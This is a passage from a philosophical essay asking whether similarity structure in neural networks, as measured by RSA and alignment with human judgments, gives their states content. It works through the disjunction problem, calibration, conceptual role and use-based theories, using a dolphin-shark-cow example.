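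Pictures of animals produced these activations, and villages did not. Laakso and Cottrell rely on the same kind of fact when they label each point with the sample that produced it, as do researchers using RSA when they label the rows of their matrices with the items they showed. If this is what connects the activations to animals, the connection comes from their cause, and the distances between the activations contribute nothing to it.

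Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity of content would be useless even if someone could define it. A theory of meaning should specify when a sentence is true, and similarity of meaning isn't enough for that. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a person in a coma isn't dead. This objection is serious for a theory of language, but it matters less to a psychologist who wants to predict which pictures two systems will confuse, because degrees of similarity may be enough for that.

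### Mistakes that people and the network share

A theory that connects a state to dogs through causes rather than distances still has to allow for mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, show how hard this is with a problem that Fodor raised in 1987 and called the disjunction problem. Suppose a dog usually activates a state, but a horse in poor light sometimes activates it too. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the horse caused an error. But the state's causes fit the meaning "dog or badly lit horse" just as well, and in that case there was no error. It is also unclear why the state should be about the dog rather than another part of the causal chain, such as the light the dog reflects or the image in the eye.

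Landau and Keren use the argument against the claim that different models converge on a single reality. They accept that alignment measures can show that models organise information in similar ways. But these measures can't show why a state has one content rather than another, or distinguish a correct representation from an error.

Agreement with human similarity judgments doesn't show whether a network has represented something correctly. Suppose a test set contains a photograph of a horse at dusk, and people judge it to be similar to the dogs. If the network also places it near the dogs, its score goes up, whether both have mistaken the horse for a dog or both have correctly registered a doglike outline. If the network places the photograph with the other horses, its score goes down, even though it has grouped the horse correctly. Agreement with people can't define what counts as an error,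 because the score treats human judgments as correct even when they are mistaken.

Gröger and colleagues' correction for wide networks removes agreement that could arise by chance. The disjunction problem is different, because it would remain even if two networks matched perfectly and chance could not explain the match. Landau and Keren conflate the two problems when they suggest that the correction shows the disjunction problem occurring in practice.

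A related worry is that similarity comes in degrees, while a belief is true or false. In *Anxiety about the internal*, a philosophy blog post, Jacobson argues that similarity can't provide conditions for truth. A commenter replied that it can still provide conditions for accuracy. A toddler's blocky toy aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular aircraft than a hobbyist's kit, though neither is true or false. This is a good reply, but the commenter adds that accuracy requires a definite target. We can call the toy inaccurate only after deciding which aircraft it is supposed to model, and its resemblance to various aircraft doesn't decide that.

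### People as a calibrated instrument

Someone could escape the circle by denying that human mental states get their content from resemblance. Perhaps a person's mental states are about dogs because of evolution, learning and contact with dogs. Researchers could then compare networks with people, whose states they would already know how to interpret.

The history of the thermometer suggests that this can work even without a perfect initial standard. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes a problem that seemed hopelessly circular. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, scientists needed to know the temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was good enough to justify crude instruments, and later used better instruments to correct the feeling. In the 1840s, Victor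 Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind gave the same readings. Air thermometers did, even when he filled them to different pressures, but mercury thermometers made with different glass did not, so he preferred air.

Researchers can calibrate similarity judgments by comparing them with measurements of shape, light or DNA. Where the judgments prove reliable, researchers can use them for items that nobody has measured. In their experiment with animal-like solids, Cutzu and Edelman successfully calibrated judgments this way. But a calibration applies only to the quantity and range tested, so people who judge the shapes of solids accurately may still misjudge the ancestry of dolphins.

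Agreement between a network and human similarity judgments is also informative only if the two could have disagreed. A network trained on captions may have learned some of those judgments from the captions, so its agreement may do little to confirm them, at least for the similarities that captions describe.

The bigger objection is that calibration gives content to the instrument but not to everything that agrees with it. A metal railing expands in the heat, so its length rises and falls with the reading of a nearby thermometer. Bending the railing doesn't make its length a wrong measurement of temperature, because nobody uses it to measure temperature. The agreement shows only that a person could use the railing that way.

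Fodor and Lepore's question to Churchland applies here too. If human mental states are about dogs because people have had contact with dogs, we should examine the network's own contact with dogs, through pictures or text, to find out whether its states are about dogs. The network's resemblance to people is then at most a clue.

### Relations as meaning

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a state relates to a system's other states. On this view, a system has the concept of a dolphin if one of its states has the right relations to its states for swimming, breathing air, mammals and so on. People understand many words that don't refer to any object, so meaning can't consist only of referring to objects. Language models could therefore have a good deal of meaning without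 ever seeing the objects their words refer to.

If this is right, the human reference no longer needs to get its content from elsewhere. People's states and the network's states would both get their meaning from their internal relations, so comparing those relations would directly compare their meanings. Churchland held a similar position.

A theory that defines content by relations leads to holism, the view that the content of each state depends on the content of all the others. Kieval argues that if a point gets its identity from its relations to every other point, and those points get theirs in the same way, a researcher can compare two whole spaces but not a single state in each. Fodor and Lepore give the example of two people who know about Nebraska, only one of whom has heard of Guadalajara. That person can locate Nebraska by its distance from Guadalajara, and the other can't. The theory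 has to specify how much this difference changes their concepts of Nebraska. A defender can answer that similarity comes in degrees and that one missing relation among thousands changes very little. That seems right in practice, but the defender still needs to weight the relations, and people may weight them differently.

The four villages are a harder case because for any structure, however rich, we can imagine some other set of things with the same distances. A larger structure would rule out those particular villages, and a rich enough one may match another in only one way, as GPT-4's colours nearly did with those of typical viewers even without labels. But to exclude every such set, a defender has to require the relations to be of the right kind, or the states to have the right causes, and content then depends on more than internal relations.

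Distances also capture only a small part of conceptual role. Someone who knows what a dolphin is can infer that it will drown if it can't reach the surface. A dissimilarity matrix has one number for dolphin and shark and one for dolphin and cow, and neither contains that inference. Two systems could have identical matrices and draw different conclusions about dolphins. So even if Piantadosi and Hill are right about meaning, an RSA score is limited evidence that a network shares people's concepts. Because their theory separates meaning from reference, the score could show that a network thinks of dolphins as people do without showing that its thoughts match any facts about dolphins.

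### Use and success

According to Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state represents something if its relation to that thing helps explain how the system succeeds at tasks it has come to do through evolution, learning or design. Similarity structure can be the relevant relation, but only if the system uses it.

One of Shea's examples is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the connections between cells correspond to distances in the rat's surroundings. The rat appears to use these connections to choose a route. If a connection links two places that aren't close, the rat may take a bad route, and we can call the connection an error. Waves sort the pebbles on a beach by size, so the pebbles' positions also correspond to their sizes, but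 the beach doesn't use this correspondence for anything.

This approach offers a solution to the disjunction problem. If a state helps an animal succeed by getting it to approach dogs, and the animal gains nothing by approaching badly lit horses, then the state is about dogs, and it is an error when a horse triggers it.

Landau and Keren favour this kind of account for networks. They discuss the objection that a network has no evolutionary history, using Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman's states wouldn't have settled content at first, but they could acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results. By the same reasoning, training could give a network's states functions.

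To apply the account, a researcher has to find out whether later layers use the similarities that RSA measures. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) accept a similar requirement for brains. They hold that calling activity a representation implies that other neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the activity. This experiment is much easier in a network, where a researcher could move the dolphin's vector towards the cow's and see whether the network's answers about dolphins become more like its answers about cows. If the answers don't change, the network may not use the distance between dolphin and cow, even though RSA measures it.

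Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, set a stricter standard. A structural likeness has to guide what the system does, and the system also has to be able to detect its own errors, for example by comparing information from different sources. By this standard, a frog that snaps at a dummy insect and never detects its mistake may not be representing insects. An ordinary image classifier, which processes each picture only once, would probably fail too. Its errors lead to changes during training, but a separate procedure detects them by comparing its answers with labels. Many researchers would consider a standard that excludes most image networks too strict, though it does explain what would make an error count as one for the network itself.

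The use-based approach makes content depend on the task. Its main difficulty is deciding what counts as success, because for many networks several descriptions of the task fit equally well. ImageNet training rewards a network for giving the label that people gave. A state that helps it label dogs could be about dogs or about what people call "dog", and training can't distinguish these as long as people label every dog correctly. When people label something else as a dog, training rewards the network for agreeing. A language model's training rewards it for predicting the next token, so its states could be about dogs or only about the word "dog".

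### Provisional representations

Roskies concludes more modestly that RSA finds "provisional representations", which other methods have to confirm. She argues that a state counts as a representation only if it has a function in the system, other processes use it, and it can be wrong. Brain scans analysed with RSA can show that information is present in a region, but not that later processes use it. They also don't show which neurons carry the information, because each point in a scan averages over a great many of them.

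Roskies defends RSA by arguing that psychology often relies on evidence that is no better. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people drawings of two solid objects and asked whether the objects were identical or mirror images. People took longer to answer the more the orientations differed, and psychologists concluded that people turn a mental image of the object. They drew this conclusion from response times, without access to the states that carried the image. Roskies argues that if this experiment is evidence of mental representation, RSA can be too.

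She also describes how RSA might reveal an error. Suppose a brain region arranges animals by how dangerous they are as predators, and a person's response to a mouse falls among the responses to lions and bears. If other regions place the mouse normally, we could say the person has misrepresented it as dangerous, especially if the person also runs away. The example works because we know which animals are dangerous and have some reason to think the region's responses track danger. Without both, we could say only that the mouse's position is unusual.

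Some of Roskies's reservations about RSA in brain imaging don't apply to neural networks. Researchers can record every unit's activation directly instead of inferring it from blood flow, and they can intervene on any layer. They therefore have little excuse for leaving a good RSA score as a provisional result. But interventions can show only whether the network uses the structure that RSA measures. Researchers still interpret the network's matrix through whatever they compared it with.

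### Is the network wrong about dolphins?

Suppose a network places the dolphin nearer to the shark than to the cow, as people do in the toy example. This placement is wrong if it represents kinship, since the cow is the dolphin's closer relative, but right if it represents body shape or human judgment. Fodor and Lepore point out that similar things are always similar in some respect. A small distance between dolphin and shark doesn't specify the respect, so by itself it can't be true or false.

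People's similarity judgments may not show what they know. Someone who groups dolphins with sharks may know that dolphins are mammals but be judging by shape. The grouping disagrees with the evolutionary tree, but it is a mistake about ancestry only if the question was about ancestry. If it wasn't, a network that reproduces the grouping hasn't inherited an error from people.

On Shea's account, whether a small distance between dolphins and sharks is an error depends on how the network came to use that distance. If training rewarded the network for predicting which animals share genes, and it uses the small distance to predict that dolphins and sharks share many, the distance misrepresents their kinship. If training rewarded it for predicting people's odd-one-out choices, as in AligNet, the same distance is correct as long as people group dolphins with sharks.

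Many image classifiers fit neither description. They are trained to tell dolphins from sharks, which they can do with almost any distance between the two representations that keeps them separate. If nothing later in the network depends on whether the dolphin is closer to the shark or to the cow, the order of these distances doesn't represent anything about kinship, shape or human judgment. The order agrees with people's judgments, and RSA will count that agreement, but it doesn't make the network right or wrong about anything.

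A researcher could test whether the small distance between a language model's vectors for dolphin and shark represents kinship by giving the model a new fact, for example that dolphins have a certain blood protein, and asking how likely sharks and cows are to have it too. If the model gave the shark a higher probability than the cow, and moving the dolphin's vector towards the cow's changed the prediction, that would be good evidence of a mistake about kinship. If the model gave the cow the higher probability, and moving the vector didn't change its answers, then the model would apparently store the information that dolphins are mammals somewhere other than in the distances that matched people's judgments.
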